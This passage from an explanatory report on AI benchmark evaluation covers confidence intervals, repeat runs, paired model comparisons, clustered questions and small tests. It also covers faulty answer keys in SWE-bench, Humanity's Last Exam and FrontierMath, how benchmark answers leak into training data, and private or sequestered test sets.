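Running every question K times and averaging divides only the second part by K:

standard error = √[(between-question variance + within-question variance ÷ K) ÷ n]

Three invented models, each with 77% accuracy, show the effect. Two behave like the steady and erratic agents described earlier. The third, a mixed model, always succeeds on 66% of questions, always fails on 12%, and has an even chance on the other 22%.

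| Standard error, in points | Steady | Mixed | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 questions, 1 run | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 198 questions, 4 runs | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 198 questions, 16 runs | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 792 questions, 1 run | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Four runs of 198 questions require as many replies as one run of 792, but the repeated runs don't improve the steady model's estimate and improve the mixed model's only slightly. Adding questions reduces both parts of the variance, but new questions are much harder to get because someone has to write and check them.

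Setting the temperature to zero removes the within-question variance, but Miller advises against it because it may change the model's accuracy and may move the variance into the between-question part. For example, if a model's chance of being right on true-or-false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, every chance above a half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This eliminates the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance to 1/4, which more runs cannot reduce. For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, Miller suggests scoring each answer by the probability the model gives to the right option, which removes the within-question variance without changing the model's behaviour.

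### Two kinds of accuracy

The spread between repeated runs is easy to measure, and some testers publish it as their margin of error. For a model that gives the same answers on every run, that margin would be zero. Wang (2025) objects in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this margin leaves out the choice of questions. It is the right measure only when those particular questions are what matters, as in a driving theory test that draws on a published list.

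*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions like them. The estimate can be the same for both, but the intervals differ because only the one for generalized accuracy includes the variance between questions. After 16 runs, the mixed model's benchmark accuracy would be 77% give or take 0.8 points, and its generalized accuracy would be 77% give or take 4.9 points.

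The usual shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gives the interval for generalized accuracy, or accuracy on similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, calls it valid for that purpose but too wide for benchmark accuracy, or accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence that one would do better on similar questions remains weak. A tester who runs each question only once can't separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question, and so can't calculate the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy without further assumptions.

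The study also tried generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields that AI testers seldom use. A simple version assumes

log(chance of a right answer ÷ chance of a wrong one) = model's ability − question's difficulty

and treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve. A model with an ability of 1.2 has a 77% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 1.2. The software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together.

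Keller and colleagues applied this approach to 22 leading models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages but had narrower intervals. This gain in precision depends on the assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve, though an analyst can check some of them against the data.

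The difficulty estimates are also useful on their own. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their results varied more between questions. A tester paying for extra replies should therefore spend more on new questions for the table task and more on repeat runs for the logic task.

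### Comparing two models

Most readers want to know whether one model is better than another. Suppose models A and B both answer the 198 questions once, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 145 | 15 |
| A wrong | 7 | 31 |

A scores 80.8% and B 76.8%, a gap of 4.0 points. Someone who has only the two percentages can combine the standard errors, 2.8 and 3.0 points, as if the models had answered different questions:

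unpaired standard error = √(2.8² + 3.0²) = 4.1 points

This ignores the 176 questions on which the models got the same mark. A paired comparison gives each question +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise, then finds the standard error of the average. If A alone is right on b questions and B alone on c, it works out as

paired standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n = √(22 − 64/198) ÷ 198 = 2.4 points

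The 95% interval for A's lead narrows from −4 to 12 points down to −0.6 to 8.6 points, which still includes zero. With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer. If A and B were equally good, the 22 questions that separate them would behave like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7, in either direction, would occur about 13% of the time. A is probably the better model, but the evidence is not strong.

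Pairing helps because models tend to get the same questions wrong. To calculate a paired standard error, a reader needs each model's result on every question, which many developers don't publish. Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that the paired standard error of the gap between two scores is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For a model that scores 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, that is 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points could easily be due to chance.

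Averaging over repeat runs also reduces uncertainty more for a comparison between models than for a single score. Pairing the models' results by question cancels much of the between-question variance, and in Wang's data, variation between runs usually accounted for most of the rest. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with accuracies near 50% would need to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

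### Finding a two-point gap

A tester can work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Power is the chance that the test will detect a real gap of a given size. The usual target is 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equally good. The number of questions is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference per question ÷ gap²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Models A and B disagree on one question in nine, which makes the variance about 0.11. To detect a gap of 2 points between two models like these, the tester needs

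n = 7.84 × 0.11 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200 questions

Without pairing, each model would need to answer about 6,500 questions, and GPQA Diamond has 198. On a test that size, a real 2-point gap between models like A and B would be statistically significant only about one time in eight, and a real 4-point gap about 40% of the time.

Running each question more times can make up for only part of a shortage of questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions and two models that give fairly inconsistent answers from run to run, using ten runs instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap between their scores from about 13 points to about 7.5. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

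In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. From the typical spread, they calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 a 1-point one. These figures cover only variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. Nine runs can therefore establish that one agent is 2 points better on those tasks, but not whether it would be better on 500 others.

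### Questions that come in groups

The standard-error formula assumes that the marks are independent. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong. The clustered standard error allows for this:

(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks for two different questions in the same group, s̄ is the overall score, and the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. A pair adds a positive amount when both answers are right or both are wrong. If all the marks within each group were the same, each group would count as a single question.

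If every group has m questions and marks in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, if the 198 questions were about 66 passages, with three questions each, and ρ were 0.5, the variance would double. The standard error would rise from 3.0 to 4.2 points, as if the test had only 99 questions.

Miller calculated the standard error with and without the correction for Anthropic models on three tests. The correction made little difference on RACE-H, a reading test. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and tripled it on DROP, another reading test.

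Even a small correlation between results within a group matters when the groups are large. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects. The project accounts for about 3% of the variance in a typical agent's results, yet 40 tasks from two projects are about as informative as 26 chosen at random.

The effect was far stronger for maths problems built from templates, in which only details such as the names and numbers change. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, so it contained the true score 99% of the time in the first case and only 51% in the second.

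Clustered methods also become unreliable with very few groups, because a handful of templates can't show how much templates differ. With ten templates, resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results that include more groups and widens the interval accordingly, which raised that share to at least 93%.

### Tests of 30 or 40 problems

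In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied competition maths tests, which are often small. AIME'24 has 30 problems and AMC'23 has 40, so one more right answer adds 3.3 or 2.5 percentage points. They ran nine small open models with 20 different random seeds. A seed is a number that sets a program's random choices, so each new seed amounts to a repeat run.

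"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" describes the standard deviation between seeds as 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is too high, since independent answers to the 30 questions in AIME'24 can't give a standard deviation above √(0.25 ÷ 30), or 9.1 points. It may be the gap between the best and worst runs. In the paper's table of results from ten seeds, the standard deviations for AIME'24 are mostly between 2 and 9 points, which is still more than many of the improvements researchers were announcing.

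Several groups had recently reported such improvements from further training of a small DeepSeek model. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several maths tests for its Open-RS models. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the three Open-RS versions ten times each on AIME'24 and found average scores of 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, against 28.7% for the original model. They confirmed an improvement for another model, DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0%.

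They recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. Averaging over more seeds reduces the uncertainty from run-to-run variation, but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems. For the original DeepSeek model, the standard-error formula gives 8.3 points for one run. The runs varied with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the between-question part is √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.8 points. Ten runs therefore lower the standard error for generalized accuracy only from 8.3 to 6.9 points, which leaves an interval of more than 13 points either way.

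### When the usual formula fails

The 1.96 in the usual interval comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that the distribution of averages approaches as the number of questions grows. The approximation is inaccurate with few questions or a score near 0% or 100%. A score of 20 out of 20 has a standard error of √(1 × 0 ÷ 20) = 0, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%. At 19 out of 20, the interval extends to 105%. The bootstrap also gives the perfect score an interval of zero width, because resampling 20 right answers always gives 20 right answers.

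Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks with known accuracies. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, did well at every size:

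[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a score of 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. A simple Bayesian method does about as well. It first assumes that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely, then updates on the marks, which gives 84% to 99.9% for the same score.

For 152 correct answers out of 198, the Wilson interval runs from 70.4% to 82.1% and the usual one from 70.9% to 82.7%, so either will do. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works for thousands of questions. They argue for the alternatives because these take no extra effort and nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough for the usual method.

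Bayesian methods are more useful when a small test has several levels, such as runs within tasks and tasks within subjects. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this from the UK AI Security Institute. The software estimates all the levels together and uses results from one group to inform the estimates for the others. Suppose a model gets 19 of 20 questions right in one subject, or 95%, while its results in other subjects suggest a starting estimate of 75%, weighted as if it came from 20 questions. The combined estimate is (19 + 15) ÷ 40, or 85%. If the subject had 200 questions, the estimate would move much less from the raw score.

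They applied the method to four models on the agent benchmark GAIA, where high costs limited them to about ten runs per task in each setting. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. A statistical model that gave each task its own chance of success fitted these results better than a simpler one. The fitted effects suggest that more reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but didn't clearly help o1 on the hardest tasks.

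One of their rules is to conclude that two models perform equally well if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This is risky because two models that each get 15 out of 20 on separate tests have identical intervals, yet the true gap between them could be more than 25 points. To show that two models are equivalent, a tester needs an interval for the gap that is narrow enough to rule out any difference that matters.

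### The best of many

All these intervals assume that the tester didn't pick the score because it was high. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against selecting the best run after looking at the results. In one of the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over ten runs, and its best run reached 26.4%. A developer who published only that run would be reporting a real result but overstating the model's average accuracy by 2.5 points. Chance alone predicts a gap of about 2.2 points, because the best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation here was 1.4 points.

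Choosing among models has the same effect. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model, and the standard error of the gap between any two is 2.4 points, as it was for A and B. On average, the top version will score about 3 points above the mean of the 20. Significance tests don't prevent this by themselves. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

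The developer can correct for the number of comparisons or test the winner again. Rerunning the same questions removes the luck in the winner's replies, but only a test on new questions can show whether it also won because the original questions happened to suit it.

### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval covers the random variation from drawing questions and generating replies, but not mistakes in the test. If six of the 198 answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows every answer will score 97%, and repeating the test will only make that figure look more certain. If the model saw some of the questions in training, they no longer represent the pool of similar questions, and the whole interval may be too high. If the test is a poor match for the job a buyer has in mind, the interval doesn't show how accurate the model is at that job.

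Adding questions makes these errors harder to notice, because it narrows the interval without correcting the score. With 20,000 questions, the interval around 77% would be only 0.6 points either way, but if 3% of the answer key were wrong, the true accuracy could be well outside it.

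## Wrong answer keys, faulty tests and leaked questions

Several leading benchmarks have had error rates well above 3%. People who rechecked the questions, answer keys and tests often found faults in more than a tenth of the items.

### What a faulty item does to a score

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, describe three kinds of fault, all of which occur in GSM8K, the set of school maths problems:

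- The key is wrong. Four girls raise $2,180 for a carnival, but the key gives $2,280 because its author added up the wrong amounts.
- The question is ambiguous. Ezra reads 300 books in an hour, twice as many as Ahmed, and then decides to read 150 more. The key's total is right only if Ahmed keeps reading too, and the question doesn't mention whether he does.
- The marking is wrong. A program accepts "$7" as the price of some ice cream but rejects "$7.00".

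Suppose a share f of the items is faulty. A model gets a share θ of the sound items right, and on a share g of the faulty ones it gives the reply that the key or test accepts. Then

score = (1 − f) × θ + f × g

If g is zero, even a model that makes no mistakes can't score above 1 − f. The table shows the effect when 5% of the items are faulty and g is zero.

| Accuracy on sound items | Score | Share of failures that come from faulty items |
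|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 72% |

Near the top of the scale, faulty items cause most of the remaining failures, so small differences between models' scores there may have little to do with ability. Faulty items can even reverse the ranking. A second model that gets 95% of the sound items right would score 90.3% if it never gave the keyed answer on the faulty ones. But if it gives the keyed answer on 60% of them, because it makes the same mistakes as the question writers or has memorised the key, it scores 93.3% and overtakes the better model.

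Faulty items can also hide real weaknesses, because people who know a test contains errors may blame the test for the last few points a model loses. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still made real mistakes on elementary word problems.

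### Coding tests that reject correct programs

Each SWE-bench task and the tests that grade it come from a real repair to an open-source project. A programmer wrote the tests to check that repair, so they may require details that another correct repair lacks. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

That did not remove all the faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

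- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the code that the instructions didn't specify. One task asks for a tool to read type hints, and the tests fail any program that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the instructions never mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One repair had fixed three problems with a mathematical function. The instructions describe only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
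- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

If the remaining 362 tasks are all sound, about 16% of SWE-bench Verified is faulty. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, close to that maximum.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the leading score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's subsequent audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and searched the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks were broken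 (27% of the 731). In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34%). OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and has withdrawn its recommendation.

The leading model scored 80.3% even though the engineers judged about a third of the tasks to be broken. They counted 482 sound tasks, and the model passed about 587, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those have tests that check too little and accept incomplete repairs. The engineers saw that as the main fault in about 69 tasks, so even if the model passed all of them, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other main faults. In those, it may have guessed the unstated requirements or remembered them. The faults therefore push scores both up and down, and nobody can correct a published score by simply adding back the points lost to broken tasks.

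Agent benchmarks have similar problems. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because of known errors. τ-bench also counted empty responses as successes on some tasks, so an agent could pass them by doing nothing. In OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer, websites changed after the benchmark came out. The marking program could no longer find the parts of the page it was meant to check, and agents lost marks for work they had done.

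### A filter that collects bad questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was meant to be too hard for current models, so it accepted a question only if leading models failed it. But a correct answer also counts as a failure when the answer key is wrong. In the table above, a model that is right on 90% of sound items fails 14.5% of all items, and about a third of those failures come from faulty items. A benchmark built only from those failures would be about a third faulty, even if only one in twenty submitted questions was faulty. The exam's reviewers were unlikely to catch every faulty question, since they didn't have to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

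FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with a search agent and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers (FutureHouse's own figure is 29%) and supported about half, while the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer is oganesson. Only a handful of oganesson atoms have ever existed, all made in laboratories, and chemists expect the element to be a solid rather than a gas.

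The exam's makers then had experts check its biology, chemistry and health questions, and the experts disagreed with the key on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% when one expert's dissent was enough to count a question as disputed, which is closer to FutureHouse's method. Most of the gap between 29% and 18% therefore seems to come from the rule for counting disputes. The makers also point out that experts often disagree about difficult medical questions, so a disputed answer is not always wrong.

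In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models attempted the question repeatedly, and in-house experts made the decision. They accepted 668 questions as they were, corrected 1,143 and left 689 marked as uncertain.

Not all of the 1,143 had a wrong answer, because the corrections include changes to the stored explanations, which are not used in marking. The published scores can be used to estimate how many questions had their wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on those questions and 9.95 points on all the text-only questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95 ÷ 38.04, or about 26%, of the text-only set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the table of results, and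 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

Corrected keys also make models look less overconfident. If the key is wrong, a right answer given with high confidence raises the model's calibration error. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a scale of 100.

Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more from the corrections than its rivals did. A more serious concern is that language models helped to check and repair the questions. The new key may therefore favour answers that models tend to give, which would raise every model's score. The corrections broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the models unchanged.

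### From one in twenty to 42%

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mostly unpublished maths problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days. The paper announcing the benchmark, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in twenty. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark, warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

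The final count was higher still, at 147 faulty problems out of 350, or 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version of 12 June fixed 135 of these problems and removed the other 12, leaving 338 in the benchmark. The most difficult tier was no worse than the others, with 19 faulty problems out of 50, or 38%.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. If each one made the stored answer wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly could have scored at most 58% on the old version. On the new version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest. Scores rose for all models, but the rankings stayed similar.

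The 2024 estimate came from a random sample, so biased selection doesn't explain why it was so low. Unless the problems that Epoch AI added later were much worse, the second reviewers must have caught only a small share of the errors, perhaps one in eight. Checking such a problem properly can mean solving it again, which takes a person hours. By 2026 models could solve most of the problems, which is probably why an AI-assisted review found so many more errors.

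### Where an audit starts

The 59.4% from SWE-bench Verified is the share of faulty tasks among those OpenAI audited, not in the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tasks are bound to be more common among these. To estimate the rate for the whole benchmark, an auditor would also need to check a random sample of the 362 tasks that o3 solved. If one in twenty of those were faulty, there would be about 18 more faulty tasks, and the overall rate would be 20%.

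An audit of failures also misses faults that help models. If a test accepts an incomplete repair, the task looks solved and is never audited. Such tests are most likely to be found in the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. OpenAI used its own model to choose the tasks, so an audit based on another company's model would probably have found a somewhat different set of faults.

The SWE-Bench Pro filter checked for faults in both directions, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed it. The counts of 200 and 249 broken tasks are therefore minimums, provided the reviewers' judgements are right. Zhai and colleagues reviewed every question in Humanity's Last Exam, and Epoch AI reviewed all of FrontierMath, so their counts don't have this problem.

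### Finding bad items from the marks

Reviewing every item takes a lot of work in a benchmark as large as MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. Truong and colleagues use the marks that many models have already received to decide which items people should review first.

Their method starts from the usual practice of summarising a model by its average score. The average makes sense if the test measures a single ability, and each model's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on its ability and the item's difficulty, as in the simple statistical model that Keller and colleagues used. Stronger models then have a better chance than weaker ones on every item. If the strong models fail an item that the weak ones pass, the item is probably faulty. An invented example with six models shows the pattern.

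| Model's total score | Mark on a sound item | Mark on a suspicious item |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 85% | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation with total score | 0.84 | −0.65 |

Truong and colleagues tried this item–total correlation and two measures of how success on one item correlates with success on others. All three should be positive for a sound item. They chose items for review using the average correlation between an item and every other item, adjusted for marks that can only be 0 or 1.

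They applied the method to nine benchmarks, using published results from between 40 and 91 models. For each benchmark, a suitable reviewer, such as a doctor or a native Thai speaker, examined the 50 most suspicious items. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. On GSM8K, the search found 16 bad questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed.

Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), an article from the researchers' own university, misstates a figure from the paper it covers. The paper found that about one question in twenty was invalid, and only in GSM8K, but the article reports that as many as one benchmark in twenty is invalid. According to the article, most benchmark makers agreed that better measurement was needed, but many were reluctant to commit to continuous upkeep.

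Revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest among the models compared. A few questions can cause a jump that large when scores are close together, as they tend to be on a test that leading models have nearly mastered. On Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, the corrections affected far more questions but barely changed the rankings. The gaps between models were mostly larger on these tests, and the errors seem to have lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts.

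Many of the faults in GSM8K were in the marking. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model check the first 100 questions, then reviewed its verdicts and found about 30 faulty items. In about 28 of these, the marking program had marked down correct replies because of their format. About one had a wrong answer key and one was ambiguous.

The statistical search can miss faults. If no model's answer matches a wrong key, every model scores zero and the item looks very hard. The search can also flag a sound item that needs a different skill from the rest of the test. It works better with more models and more varied ones, and the researchers recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. However, many models share training data and design, so 80 models provide much less information than 80 people would.

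Recognising some faults also takes local knowledge. In a question from a Thai exam, a doctor is rushing to an emergency when the national anthem starts, and people are expected to stand still. The keyed answer is to keep running, but by a route where nobody will see. The reviewer judged that simply running was more moral, and classed the question as ambiguous.

### How answers leak

Contamination means that a model's training data contains benchmark items or their answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where benchmark files and discussions of their questions are often available. Training data can also contain the answers without the benchmark itself. For example, the repairs in SWE-bench are part of the public history of popular projects, and the release notes describe many of them.

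If a share c of the items has leaked and the model gets a share r of those right, its score rises from its true accuracy θ to

score = θ + c × (r − θ)

If a fifth of a test's questions leaked into the training data of two models, and both answer 95% of those correctly, the one with a true accuracy of 60% scores 67% and the one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 91%. The leak shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 24. If only the weaker model had trained on the leaked questions, the gap would be 23 points.

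OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company's reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the instructions don't mention. The model wrote in its reasoning that the project had added this option in about version 4.1. Faulty tasks can therefore help reveal leaks, because a model that meets an unstated requirement has probably seen the answer. The evidence is weaker when a good programmer might guess the requirement from the surrounding code.

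### Asking a model what it remembers

A tester can check for leaks by asking a model to recite the answers. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the full details of each SWE-bench Verified task and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach between turns. A grader rated how much each model revealed beyond what it had been told. For the strongest cases, another grader checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

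OpenAI reports that all three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Its published examples are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number. It described the problem and reproduced the repair, including the exact new pattern for valid usernames. It is hard to explain this without a leak.
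- GPT-5.2 was told that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the repair, which also covers a missing password. Most of the repair follows from the hint, but the part about the password doesn't.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and a comment word for word. The repair had deleted those lines, so they were already in the project beforehand. The model had evidently seen the project's code, but the quotation doesn't prove that it had seen the repair.

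Seeing an answer in training can improve a model's performance on a question even if the model can't recite the answer. A model may also remember a task it could have solved anyway. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, but its account doesn't include the size of the effect, so readers can't correct the scores for it.

Developers can also search their training data for the text of the questions. Outsiders usually can't, and a simple search misses translations and rewordings.

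### Fresh questions

Another test for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and compare a model's scores on the old and new sets. A model that scores 85% on the old set and 75% on the new one may have memorised part of the old set, or the new questions may be harder. An older model, trained before the original benchmark came out, can help separate these explanations. If its score drops from 60% to 58%, the new questions are probably only slightly harder, and about 8 of the 10 points the newer model lost need another explanation.

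The comparison needs a lot of questions. With 200 in each set and a model that gets about 80% right, the standard error of the difference is 4 points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Rewording the old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but a lower score may be due to worse wording rather than memorisation, as with the reworded GSM8K problems described earlier.

A tester can instead use questions that didn't exist when the developer collected the training data, such as problems from last month's maths competition. If a model does much worse on problems published after its cutoff date than on earlier ones, contamination is a likely cause. But developers don't always publish exact cutoff dates, and they may add newer material in later stages of training. The later problems may also be harder, or a "new" problem may closely resemble an old one. If the model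 can search the web during the test, it may find the answers there regardless of its cutoff date.

New questions can also end up in the training data of later models. SWE-bench dates from 2023, so all of its original repairs predate the training cutoffs of today's leading models, and testers can't use the repair dates to separate clean tasks from leaked ones.

### Keeping the questions private

To help keep benchmark questions out of training data, OpenAI recommends that benchmark makers password-protect their files and add canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that developers can search for to find and remove the files. A canary string works only if developers do this filtering and people who copy the questions also copy the string.

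Private questions offer better protection against leaks. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, and Phan and colleagues kept a set of exam questions private. For GDPval, which OpenAI holds up as an example for other benchmarks, professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers mark the results. Public material leaks to varying degrees. When OpenAI ran its recall test on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory.

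Private test questions tend to become less private with use, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the developer the questions, which it could keep. Benchmark makers can replace the questions regularly, as Artificial Analysis did with AA-Omniscience, but scores on the new set are then not comparable with the old ones unless someone runs the older models on the new questions. That is possible only while those models are still available.

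NIST (2026) launched a programme in July to test models on sequestered data, which stays under the tester's control. Organisations supply a dataset and a task that nobody else has access to. Developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The data owners learn how leading models perform on their task, and the developers can compare their models with others on the same terms.

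The programme, called AI Technology Evaluation, is still very small, having started with three tests and the results of one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. According to NIST's announcement, all three tests involve analysing images. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks in four phases, at a pace that depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. For now, it warns against expecting similar results on new data or tasks. Participation is voluntary, so the results may leave out models whose developers expect them to do badly.

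### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't find errors in questions they aren't allowed to see. Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025 with most of its questions public, and FutureHouse had published its objections by July. The errors in FrontierMath went uncorrected for about 19 months, and Epoch AI itself eventually found them. Until then, readers had little information about the errors beyond an estimated rate of one in twenty. The public will likewise have to rely on NIST and the data owners to check the answer keys for NIST's tests.

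A private benchmark that one competitor can read gives the others reason to doubt its rankings, even if that competitor never trains on it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. According to the 2024 announcement, it owned 300 of the questions and could see the solutions to all but a random 50, which Epoch AI held back. Comparing the scores of OpenAI's models on those 50 questions with their scores on the rest would be a partial check, though OpenAI could still see the wording of the 50, and a set that small would reveal only a large advantage.

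A benchmark's owner can keep the questions private and still allow some outside checks. Independent experts can examine a random sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement. When a new set replaces an old one, the owner can publish the old questions with their answer key and the models' replies. Outsiders could then find out how many of the past marks were wrong, although too late for some decisions based on those scores.

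## Why different testers get different scores on the same benchmark

Two testers can give a model the same questions, use the same answer key and still publish different scores, because each also chooses a prompt, a temperature, a company to run the model and a rule for failed requests. These choices often make little difference on a simple test, but they can determine which model comes first on a test of agents.

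### Simple questions

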